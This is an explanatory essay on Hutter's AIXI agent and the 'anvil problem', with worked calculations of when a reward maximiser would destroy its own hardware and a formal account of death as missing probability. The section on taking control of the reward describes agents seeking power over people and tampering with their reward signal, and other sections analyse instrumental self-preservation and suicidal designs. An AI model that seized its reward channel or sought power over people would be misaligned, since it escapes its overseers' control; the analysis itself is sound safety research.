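# AIXI's indifference to its own hardware, and whether that disqualifies it as a model of intelligence

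## What is AIXI, and where does its hardware appear in the definition?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first published it in 2000 as a theoretical answer to the question of how an agent should act if it starts out knowing nothing about its world. The agent considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives the simpler ones more weight, drops those that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wrote that there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that it was meant to be a formal gold standard for general AI.

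A physical AIXI would need a machine to run on, but AIXI's definition never refers to one. Critics infer that such an agent would let something destroy its machine in return for a slightly larger reward. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this objection the anvil problem, after an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own head. The objection's strength depends on what the definition includes and omits.

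### Actions, percepts and histories

In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards may be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

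A history is the full record of an agent's actions and percepts in order. For example, suppose a box has a lamp and two buttons, L and R. Pressing a different button from last time lights the lamp and gives a reward of 1. The first press, or pressing the same button again, leaves the lamp dark and gives a reward of 0. An agent that presses L, then R, then R again has the history L, (dark, 0), R, (lit, 1), R, (dark, 0).

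The rule inside the box is the environment. Given any history and a new action, it determines the next percept, or a probability for each possible percept if chance is involved. A policy is the agent's rule, which maps each history to an action. "Always press L" is a policy, and so is "press the button you did not press last time", which earns the most reward here. The environment and the policy may both use the whole history. Hutter does not assume that the past stops mattering after a few cycles, or that any situation ever occurs twice.

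### From a known environment to an unknown one

Hutter introduces AIXI through an easier case, in which the agent knows the true environment, μ, from the start. This agent, which he calls AIμ, can calculate the expected total reward of every policy and follow the best one. It is optimal by construction, and Hutter says it is unremarkable, since it restates ordinary decision theory for sequential choices. The whole difficulty is assuming that the agent knows μ.

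AIXI replaces the known environment with a weighted mixture of all computable ones. The weights come from the general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Each candidate environment is a program, q, that takes in the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Its starting weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. These starting weights form the universal prior, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and favours the simple ones. Environments with an element of chance need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities can total less than 1, and mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure.

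AIXI then learns by discarding every program that would have printed something other than the percept that arrived. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Solomonoff proved that, for prediction alone, the mixture's expected squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to less than a finite bound, roughly a third of the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment, so the errors must shrink to zero.

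The guarantee is narrower for an agent that acts. Hutter shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones along the history the agent actually produces. But to choose well, an agent also needs good predictions about the actions it does not take, and he notes that the convergence result does not supply them.

### The equation

In 2012 Hutter gave the simplest version of AIXI in one line. In cycle *k*, with a last cycle *m*, the agent's action is

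$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *U* is a universal Turing machine (an abstract computer that can run any program), and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q*.

The line is easiest to read from the right. A possible future is a particular run of actions and percepts from now until cycle *m*. For each one, the last sum adds up the weights of every program that, when *U* runs it on all the actions, prints exactly the past percepts followed by that future's percepts. This sum measures how probable the future is. The square bracket holds the future's total reward, and multiplying that reward by the sum gives the future's contribution to the expected reward.

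The remaining part of the equation is the string of alternating operations on the left. They take the maximum over actions, which the agent chooses, and the average over percepts, which it does not choose. The two operations must alternate in the order of events, because an action in cycle *k*+1 may depend on the percept from cycle *k*. Chess programs search a tree of moves and replies in much the same way, except that they use the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

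### One decision by hand

Suppose an agent faces a new two-button box that gives rewards and no observations. The agent has pressed L twice and received a reward of 1 each time. Infinitely many programs would fit that history, but we will assume that only two do.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total weight | L pays | R pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
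| B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

A 9-bit program in which L gives no reward would have started with more weight than A and B combined, but the first press would have eliminated it.

If only one cycle remains, L is worth 1 under both programs. R is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent presses L.

With two cycles left, the agent's first choice changes from L to R. Pressing L first gives a reward of 1 but no evidence about which program is right, since A and B agree about L. The best last press is then L again, for a total of 2. Pressing R first shows which program is right. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, which rules out program B, and the agent then presses L for a total of 1. With probability 0.2 the reward is 4, which rules out program A, and the agent presses R again for a total of 8. The expected total from pressing R first is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, which is higher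 than 2.

The expected total reaches 2.4 only because alternating maximum and average lets the second press depend on the first percept. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance would expect 2 from pressing L twice, 1.8 from pressing each once, and 1.6 from pressing R twice, so it would never press R. The agent here has no separate instruction to explore. It tries R because, over two cycles, the expected gain from learning what R does exceeds the expected reward given up on the first press.

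A wrong guess about R loses the agent one unit of reward. Hutter gives a harsher example with two possible environments, in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the other to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The two environments differ only in which action leads where. An agent with no prior information can do well in at most one of them, and it gets no second try. So nobody can prove that AIXI does nearly as well as AIμ in every environment. Hutter proves the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

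### How far ahead the agent looks

The last cycle, *m*, sets the agent's horizon. Hutter calls it the agent's lifetime, but it is a number the designer writes into the equation, not a prediction of how long any machine will last. He regards the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in the model.

A designer who does not want a fixed end can use a discount, which shrinks rewards the later they come. Hutter justifies the most common kind by appeal to mortality: if the agent survives each cycle with probability γ, it makes sense to multiply the reward in cycle *k* by γ to the power *k*. With γ at 0.99, rewards count for little beyond a few hundred cycles. This discount is the only part of the set-up that represents anything like the agent's death, but γ is constant whatever the agent does, so it cannot reflect that one action is more dangerous to the machine than another.

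Hutter also considers horizons that grow with the agent's age, noting that people rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. Removing the horizon altogether can make an agent postpone its reward forever. Hutter imagines a worker who, after any k consecutive days of work, may take k² days of holiday. If the worker lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If the lifetime is infinite, another day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent works forever and never collects any reward. AIμ, which knows its environment, makes the same mistake, so ignorance of the environment is not the cause.

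### A definition that no computer can run

Nobody can program AIXI. Its equation adds up weights over all programs that print a given series of percepts, and no general method can tell a program that will run forever without printing the next percept from one that is merely slow. Hutter still describes AIXI's choice of action as limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right action, though an observer could never be sure that it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter add that exact AIXI may be harder to compute than that, unless one accepts a small margin of error.

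AIXItl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that need at most *t* steps of computation per cycle. Each program is a candidate policy that proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXItl first searches through all formal proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. It excludes programs without such a proof, however well they act. In every cycle it then runs all the remaining programs and performs the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any of these remaining programs, as measured by provable estimates.

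AIXItl needs a computing time of about *t* × 2^*l* per cycle, after an even longer initial search for proofs. For programs of 1,000 bits, which is very short, the factor 2^*l* already exceeds 10^300. Practical work has used rough approximations instead. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules beforehand.

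Hutter presents AIXI as a definition and acknowledges that it is impossible to build, so that complaint adds nothing new. He separates how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it does, and the equation covers only experience. On his view, the theory reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". Critics who want to test the definition itself grant him the missing computer. They imagine a robot whose chip evaluates the equation exactly and instantly, and ask whether it would behave intelligently. If it would wreck its own chip for a trivial gain, the definition is at fault, and faster computers would not fix it.

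Since no program computes AIXI, no program can exactly simulate a world containing a chip that runs it. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, AIXI is at a higher level of incomputability than the environments in its hypothesis class.

### Where the machine would be

Hutter represents the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its private calculations, and Hutter specifies that neither machine can access the other's work tape. The agent's work tape is the nearest thing to hardware in the model, and nothing that happens in the environment can alter it.

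AIXI is modelled as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through actions and percepts. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. They write that AIXI's policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "decoupled Bayesian agent" because it has beliefs only about the environment and treats the choice of policy as independent of it. A robot, by contrast, is an embedded agent, because its computation takes place in a physical part of the world it acts on and is subject to the same laws of physics as everything else.

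AIXI's equation has no term for the machine that runs it, but a robot with AIXI's policy could still have reason to look after its body. Only reward has value for its own sake in the equation, so the hardware can have value only as a means to reward. Hutter expects that it often will, because a malfunctioning robot performs worse and earns less, so a robot trying to earn more will also maintain itself. He sees a difficulty in faults that give no warning, such as a battery that works perfectly until it is nearly empty and then stops the robot for good. In the 2012 article he imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and proposes making part of its reward proportional to its battery level and the condition of its body. Even then, the equation maximises the reward received, and the battery matters only because that reward depends on it.

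AIXI places no value on its hardware for its own sake, as is clear from the equation. But as the courier shows, it doesn't follow that AIXI misjudges the consequences of losing its hardware and so fails to protect it even as a means. Whether it does depends on which percepts the surviving programs print after the damage, and on the assumptions built into the equation about later actions.

Suppose button R in the worked example were wired to a hammer above the computer that does the sums. The table would have no column for the hammer, which could affect the decision only through programs that print low rewards after R, and neither A nor B is such a program. The figure of 2.4 would still include a second press, chosen as the better of the two given the first percept, even though the hammer would have destroyed the computer that has to choose it. The full equation likewise contains actions,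 percepts and programs, but no term for the machine that evaluates it. Every maximum after the first stands for a later decision, and the equation assumes that each of those decisions will be the one the equation selects.

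## Why would AIXI give up its hardware for a slightly larger reward?

Suppose now that L pays the usual reward, while R pays slightly more and triggers the hammer. The argument that AIXI would press R has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AIXI ranks actions by expected total reward and by nothing else.
2. The state of the hardware can therefore change the ranking only by changing the rewards that AIXI predicts.
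3. In AIXI's models, percepts keep arriving whatever happens to the hardware, and AIXI keeps choosing the best action in response.
4. So AIXI takes any action that destroys the hardware and raises the predicted reward, however small the increase.

The first premise restates AIXI's equation, which sets no minimum margin, so AIXI will choose an action whose expected reward is larger by only a millionth. The second premise follows from the first.

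Only the third premise is in dispute. A program could simulate the whole room in physical detail, including the computer under the hammer. No program can perform AIXI's calculation, but this one could represent the computer's metal and silicon. The program receives each action from outside the simulation, applies it to the robot's motors, and reads the next percept from the camera and the reward line. If the hammer crushes the simulated computer, the motors and camera still work, the next action still comes in, and the program prints another percept. A robot that relied on this model would protect its camera and reward line, because damage to either would change the percepts, but it would have no reason to protect its processor.

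The third premise is too strong as stated, because the mixture also contains programs that stop printing when the hammer falls. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall in probability from these programs as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. The argument therefore depends on how much weight those programs have.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "the predicted reward" means the expected total over all remaining cycles, the conclusion follows from the first premise alone and holds for every reward maximiser, including one that knows exactly what the hammer does. Such an agent would normally refuse the trade, because losing all later rewards lowers the total. Critics, however, have in mind a larger reward in the current cycle. An extra 0.01 now raises the total by 0.01 only if later rewards are unchanged, and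 the argument needs the third premise to guarantee that.

### The origin of the anvil

The anvil comes from a comment Yudkowsky posted under a blog article called *Qualitatively Confused*. Joshua Fox dates the comment to 15 March 2008 in *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Yudkowsky was replying to a reader who thought that AIXItl would give us a working AI if we had enough computing time. He argued, without a derivation, that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. He added in brackets that the agent would be testing a hypothesis under which the anvil should bring a reward.

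Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox developed the point in a 2012 book chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*. In passages that Fox quotes in the wiki entry, they argue that AIXI's definition assumes the agent will keep choosing the best action up to its horizon, even when the destruction of its implementation was predictable. An early version of the entry concludes that AIXI "would not care if an anvil was about to drop on its head". This failure to get out of the way differs slightly from Yudkowsky's complaint, in which the agent drops the anvil itself.

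Neither complaint mentions AIXI getting anything in exchange for its hardware. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, comes closer. It repeats an observation, already familiar on the site, that a physical approximation of AIXI is likely to destroy itself "for spare parts", meaning that it would trade its hardware for something useful. The post treats this as a mild failure. It focuses on the risk that the agent would come to doubt that its decisions have any effect and start behaving erratically.

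It is unclear who first proposed the version with a slightly larger reward, but it follows from the equation if one accepts the third premise, and a real robot could easily face such a choice. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot that earns part of its reward from its battery level, and the robot's computer drains the battery. A model in which the computer plays no part in choosing actions would predict that cutting the computer's power leaves the battery fuller and the reward slightly higher. The robot would then have a reason to switch off its own computer, unless the reward also dropped when the computer lost power.

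### How certain AIXI would have to be

Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that the agent currently receives 0.5 in every cycle, and that it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per cycle. Staying intact is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, which adds up to 5.0. Smashing the hardware pays 0.51 immediately. After that, with probability *p*, the usual rewards continue, and they are worth 4.5 from today's point of view. Otherwise the agent gets nothing more. Smashing is the better choice if

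$$0.51 + 4.5\,p > 5.0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{4.49}{4.5} \approx 0.998$$

An agent that is 99% sure its rewards would continue after it smashed its hardware should therefore keep the hardware. Smashing it would be worth 0.51 + 4.455 = 4.965, which is less than the 5.0 from keeping it. The extra reward of 0.01 is too small to make up for a 1% chance of losing 4.5.

More generally, if the usual reward is *r*, the gain is *g* and the discount factor is γ, the agent smashes its hardware only if its doubt is small enough:

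$$1 - p < \frac{g\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\, r}$$

In the example, the agent smashes its hardware only if it thinks the chance of losing its later rewards is below about 1 in 450. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold falls to 1 in 4,950, because a more patient agent has more future reward to lose. A larger immediate reward has the opposite effect. With the original discount factor, if smashing gave a reward of 1, the highest possible, the agent would do it whenever it assigned a probability above 0.89 to its later rewards continuing.

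The universal prior can easily make the agent confident enough to pass the 0.998 threshold. Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history, and they differ only in whether the rewards continue after the hammer falls. If the program in which they stop is eight bits longer than the other, it gets 1/257 of the weight, and the agent keeps its hardware. If it is nine bits longer, it gets 1/513, and the agent smashes the hardware. A single typed character usually takes eight bits, and an extra instruction that identifies the computer and ends the rewards when it breaks could easily be longer than that.

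But the program in which the rewards stop may not need an extra instruction. The simulation described earlier reads its percepts from the camera and the reward line, but another program might read them from a socket on the computer's circuit board. When the hammer crushes the board, the ordinary physics of that simulation is enough to end the signal or turn it into noise. Where the simplest programs read their percepts depends on the machine's wiring, the universal Turing machine that defines program length, and the agent's experience, which might include earlier damage. The equation alone does not determine whether *p* is above or below 0.998, so the small-gain argument depends on an assumption about the simplest models.

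AIXI doesn't need to be nearly certain that its usual rewards will continue if some program predicts higher rewards after the blow than before it. Suppose one program predicts a reward of 1 in every later cycle, with a present value of 9.0. If all other programs predict no reward after the blow, AIXI smashes its hardware once that program's probability exceeds 4.49/9, or just under one half. If the other programs already give a probability of 0.95 that the usual rewards continue, the program predicting higher rewards needs a probability of only about 0.024.

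In a list of open social questions about AIXI, Hutter writes that it would probably commit suicide if its upbringing led it to believe in heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, and probably would not if it believed in hell. In the example, a guaranteed heaven is worth 9.0 even if the act itself earns no reward. The agent that believes in heaven expects a large gain, so its behaviour isn't evidence that AIXI would give up its hardware for a small one.

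The agent is also harder to deter when it expects a larger gain. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written partly as a dialogue, discusses a human trainer who punishes AIXI for dangerous behaviour. One speaker suggests that if AIXI expects a big reward for being destroyed, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as its maximal future reward to hold it back. In the numbers used here, an agent that is certain of heaven and also receives 0.51 for the blow expects 9.51, so deterring it takes an expected punishment of more than 4.51. An agent certain that its usual rewards will continue expects only 5.01, so anything above 0.01 deters it. The essay also points out that it is too late to punish an AIXI that has already smashed itself, so the punishment has to arrive while the machine still works.

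### The last cycle

In one situation, any gain is enough, whatever the agent believes about the hammer. If the designer has fixed a last cycle, *m*, rewards after it don't count. In that cycle, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, so it chooses 0.51 over 0.5. AIμ would make the same choice, even though it knows that the hammer will destroy its hardware.

The effect quickly disappears as the number of cycles left before the horizon grows. The table below uses the same rewards without a discount, so every remaining cycle counts equally.

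| Cycles left, including this one | Value of staying intact | Smashing wins if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | anything, even 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | above 0.98 |
| 11 | 5.5 | above 0.998 |
| 101 | 50.5 | above 0.9998 |

Even with only one more cycle to lose, the agent needs to be 98% sure that its reward will continue if it gives up its hardware. If the designer uses a constant discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, there is no last cycle, so the exception never arises.

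The agent in the last cycle makes no mistake about the world. If its owners wanted to use the machine again afterwards, they chose the wrong *m*, because the agent ignores everything that happens after cycle *m*. Choosing a later horizon would only have postponed the problem.

### Missing value and false belief

In the last cycle, AIμ destroys its hardware because it does not value the hardware for its own sake. The same is true of every agent that maximises only reward, however accurate its beliefs are. A critic who objects to this is objecting to pure reward maximisation in general, of which AIXI is one example.

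An agent that doesn't value its hardware for its own sake will rarely make the trade for that reason alone. Suppose AIμ has its usual long future, a discount of 0.9, and a hammer that really does end its rewards. It compares the 0.51 it would get from using the hammer with the 5.0 it would get from carrying on, and leaves the hammer alone. It protects the machine purely as a means to later reward. To make it accept 0.51, we have to change what it predicts. If AIXI makes the trade many cycles before its horizon, for a gain of 0.01 and with no heaven in prospect, it must be almost certain that its usual rewards will continue, which is false if the hammer ends them.

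An agent can also value its hardware while being wrong about what the hammer does. Suppose it is certain that its rewards will survive the hammer, but it also values an intact computer for its own sake, at an extra 0.02 per cycle. Over the whole discounted future, that adds 0.2 to the value of staying intact. The agent turns down the offer of 0.51, since 5.01 is less than 5.2, but it would accept an offer of 0.75, which brings the total to 5.25. Because attachment to the machine can outweigh a small reward, refusing one does not show that an agent understands what the hammer does.

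The argument predicts that AIXI will destroy its hardware only when it gains reward by doing so. The third premise makes the machine worthless as a means to reward, so AIXI will sacrifice it for any gain, but it has no separate wish to destroy it. Suppose AIXI is certain that its usual rewards will continue, and smashing the computer yields 0.49. Its expected total from smashing is then 4.99, which is 0.01 less than if it leaves the computer alone, so AIXI does not smash it. It would give up as much as 0.01 to avoid the blow, but only because the blow would reduce its reward by that amount. Over a long working life in a complicated world, a chance to gain by destroying the hardware may be likely to come up.

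### Curiosity

AIXI explores only for the sake of later reward, as in the two-button example. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts it with agents that receive a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations. Yudkowsky's phrase "just to see what happens" suggests an interest in novelty itself, but his remark in brackets fits AIXI's behavior, since his agent is testing whether the anvil brings a reward.

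Such a test can be worth an immediate loss. Suppose that L still gives 0.5, and that the hammer button R gives either 1 at every press or 0 at every press. AIXI assigns the first possibility a probability of 0.1, so R's expected reward in this cycle is 0.1, well below L's. But under the third premise, AIXI can plan further presses. If R gives 1, AIXI will keep pressing it, for a total of 10. If R gives 0, AIXI will return to L, for a total of 4.5. Trying R once therefore has an expected total of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than the 5.0 from staying with L.

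Here AIXI gives up 0.4 of expected reward now to learn something that will guide its later presses. In the small-gain trade it receives more reward immediately and has nothing to learn. Both decisions involve the same mistake if the hammer really destroys the agent. With correct beliefs, AIXI would expect no further presses after R, so R would be worth 0.1 and AIXI would choose L.

In 2012, Hutter left open both whether curiosity might kill AIXI and whether AIXI needs an extra reward for curiosity. These are opposite worries, because an agent that needed the extra reward would be exploring too little.

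### Taking control of the reward

AIXI might also damage its surroundings by seizing control of its own reward signal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in how they receive their reward. An agent that succeeded could raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 in every cycle, which would double its total discounted reward from 5 to 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Because this gain depends on the signal lasting, the agent would have a strong reason to defend the equipment that delivers the reward.

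An agent can have this motive without any false belief about its hardware. An agent that understood how its computer worked could seize the reward signal and guard the computer too, and to an observer it would look like a careful owner of its own machine. An agent for which the third premise held might instead guard the reward line and take the processor apart for materials, which is the mistake that the anvil illustrates.

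Hutter lists the two subjects separately. In the entry on drugs, by which he means hacking the reward system, he says AIXI would probably abstain because death would make the long-term reward small. He assumes that AIXI can foresee its own death and expects little reward afterwards, which contradicts the third premise.

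## What does the mathematics say about AIXI's own death?

Hutter's remark about drugs makes sense only if AIXI can assign a probability to its own death. Martin and colleagues base their formal theory of death on the possibility that the next percept never arrives. Their theorems are about the end of percepts, which need not coincide with the destruction of the hardware.

### Programs that stop

Some programs in AIXI's mixture print a finite number of percepts and then either halt or loop forever without printing more. From then on, such a program assigns no probability to any percept, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1. For example, if the mixture gives a probability of 0.6 to a lit lamp and 0.3 to a dark one after some history, the remaining 0.1 belongs to programs that print no further percept.

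One remedy would be to admit only programs that print forever, but no general method can identify them. Identifying them is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The same obstacle prevents anyone from programming AIXI.

A mathematician can still define a mixture that leaves out the programs that stop. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that in the simpler case of pure prediction, this filtered mixture is not even limit-computable. Another repair, called Solomonoff normalisation, keeps every program but scales up the probabilities at each step until they total 1. For example, it turns 0.6 and 0.3 into 2/3 and 1/3. The normalised mixture is limit-computable, but unlike the original mixture, no program can approximate it from below with estimates that only ever rise. AIXI's standard definition uses neither repair, so its beliefs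 form a semimeasure.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

For an environment ν, the semimeasure loss after a history *h* and an action *a* is

$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

where ν(*e* | *ha*) is the probability that ν gives to *e* as the next percept. In the lamp example the loss is 0.1. In an environment that never ends it is always 0. In the earlier hammer example, the program in which the rewards stopped had 1/257 of the weight if it was eight bits longer than its rival. If that program stops printing altogether, AIXI's loss in the cycle after the blow is 1/257.

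Martin and colleagues equate this loss with the probability of death because an agent, in their theory, is only a policy, which needs a history ending in a percept to produce an action. If no percept arrives, the interaction is over. The loss in the true environment is therefore the agent's real chance of dying in that cycle, and the loss in AIXI's mixture is AIXI's estimate of that chance.

This definition can express much more than Hutter's constant discount. For any pattern of risk, including one that depends on the agent's actions, some semimeasure has exactly that pattern of losses.

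One could also model death as a permanent state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that a reward maximiser treats the two kinds of death alike if the permanent state has a reward of 0. For any environment μ that can end, they construct a companion, μ′, that cannot end. μ′ adds one percept, the death percept, which has a reward of 0. The probability of the death percept in each cycle equals μ's loss, and once it has appeared it repeats forever. All other percepts have the same probabilities as in μ.

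An agent's expected total reward is the sum, over all cycles, of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. The two environments assign the same probability to every ordinary percept, and the death percept contributes zero reward, so every policy has the same expected total in both.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a one-in-two chance that the environment ends before paying. Rewards lose half their weight with each cycle, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always taking action 2 is worth

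$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23$$

because the agent must still be alive to collect each reward. The agent therefore takes action 1. The calculation includes no penalty for dying and no explicit description of death. All of the agent's caution comes from the rewards it would miss.

### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Since the value of death stays at 0, whether an agent avoids death depends on whether its other options are worth more or less than 0. Theorems 7 and 8 state this for AIμ, which knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, and at least one available action has a value other than 0, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a deadly action whenever it has one,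 because every other action is worth less than 0.

Suppose an agent receives 0.5 in every cycle, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying alive is worth 5.0 and death is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the possible rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The usual 0.5 becomes −0.5, staying alive is worth −5.0, and death is still worth 0. The agent then takes the first deadly action it can find, although only the reward values have changed.

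Such a change is normally harmless. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which policies are optimal, provided the environment is a proper probability measure. In our example, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's total by 10 if the environment never ends. If the environment can end, an agent that dies early avoids most of the subtraction. Multiplication is still harmless, because it leaves 0 unchanged.

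The designer can restore the old behaviour by writing the death state explicitly into the environment and shifting its reward too. A permanent state that gives a reward of −1 per cycle has a value of −10, so the agent again prefers the option with a value of −5.0.

The shift also changes AIμ's decision about the hammer. On the original scale, AIμ refused to use a hammer that would give it a reward of 0.51 and then destroy its hardware. On the shifted scale, the blow is worth −0.49 and carrying on is worth −5.0, so AIμ smashes its hardware, knowing exactly what the hammer does. An observer who saw only the smashed computer could not tell whether the agent had misjudged the consequences or had foreseen and preferred them.

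Theorems 7 and 8 don't cover a mix of positive and negative rewards, but the same arithmetic applies. If certain death is available, AIμ chooses it when the best alternative has a negative expected total reward. Because AIμ compares only future rewards, an agent that has earned 0.5 in every cycle for years would choose death on learning that it will receive −0.1 in every cycle from now on.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might exploit this dependence. An agent with negative rewards would have a motive to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to find a way, and its designers would not need to specify or check a shutdown condition. They call the proposal tentative. A suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and someone would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

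The zero comes from this way of calculating value, and a designer can replace it. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that the designer assigns a utility to each whole history, including histories that end. The designer can then choose the value of death, within limits. Their guarantee that an optimal policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. A penalty that is the same whenever the agent dies breaks this condition, because a history that ends after a million cycles can agree with an endless one for all of those cycles and still differ from it in utility by the whole penalty. A penalty that shrinks with the discount, as later rewards do, meets the condition.

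### Survival as evidence

AIμ knows the risk of each action from the start, but AIXI has to estimate it. AIXI can never learn from its own death because it receives no percept afterward.

In a safe environment, one whose loss is 0 after every history, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying converges to the correct value of 0 (Theorem 9). A risky environment is harder to learn about because its Solomonoff normalisation is a safe environment that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends.

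Suppose that the lamp box is really like the mixture described above. In every cycle, whatever the agent does, the lamp is lit with probability 0.6 and dark with probability 0.3, and the box ends the interaction with probability 0.1. In the safe twin, the lamp is lit with probability 2/3 and dark with probability 1/3. When the lamp lights up, the risky hypothesis had given that percept 0.6 and the twin had given it 2/3, so the odds of the risky hypothesis against its twin fall to 0.9 of what they were. A dark lamp has the same effect, because 0.3 is also 0.9 times 1/3. After 50 survivals the odds are

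$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

of their starting value. If the two hypotheses began level, the safe one is now about 194 times as probable.

By Theorem 10, as long as AIXI's hypotheses include the twin, the odds of a risky environment against the twin never rise, on any history. Only the end of the percepts could favour the risky hypothesis, and then no agent is left to update. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI sees only the histories in which it is still alive. Other percepts can't correct the odds, even if the lamp box shows AIXI films of other agents dying, because both twins would predict those films in the same proportions and differ only on whether AIXI survives.

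The twin can catch up even if it starts with less weight than the risky hypothesis. If its shortest program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the weight, and AIXI has to survive 132 cycles before the two are equal. An agent that is actually in the risky box has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. The two figures match because each survival multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the twin by the probability of surviving under the risky hypothesis.

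So AIXI's inference is sound. Anyone who survives 132 rounds of a supposed 10% risk has good reason to doubt that the risk is real. The few agents that survive that long in a truly risky box have the same good reason to doubt the risk, even though it is real.

Their mistake can affect what they do. Suppose button L safely pays 0.5, while button R pays 0.6 but carries a 10% risk that the environment ends before paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing L forever is worth 5.0. If the risk is real, pressing R forever is worth only

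$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 2.84$$

and if R is safe, it is worth 6.0. AIμ knows that the risk is real and presses L. AIXI prefers R once it thinks the risk is less than about 32% likely to be real. Suppose that it starts at 50%, and that L is stuck for the first eight cycles, so that it can press only R. If AIXI survives, its belief in the risk has fallen to 30%. When L starts working again, AIμ would switch to it, but AIXI goes on pressing R, and every further survival makes it more confident.

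### A limit that survivors may never reach

By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle goes to 0 "with μ-probability 1" as the number of cycles goes to infinity. This holds for any given sequence of actions, even if the true environment μ is risky. The proof needs μ to be computable and relies on AIXI's universal prior, so the result doesn't extend to every agent that mixes environments.

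A statement about endless sequences holds with probability 1 if the exceptions have a total probability of 0. In the lamp box, an agent survives *n* cycles with probability 0.9^*n*, which shrinks towards 0, so all the endless histories together have probability 0. The theorem is therefore true of the lamp box under this definition, but it is empty, because the opposite claim, that the estimate never approaches 0, is true in the same sense. If "with probability 1" instead meant that an agent is certain to reach the limit, the theorem would be false, because every agent in the lamp box eventually dies.

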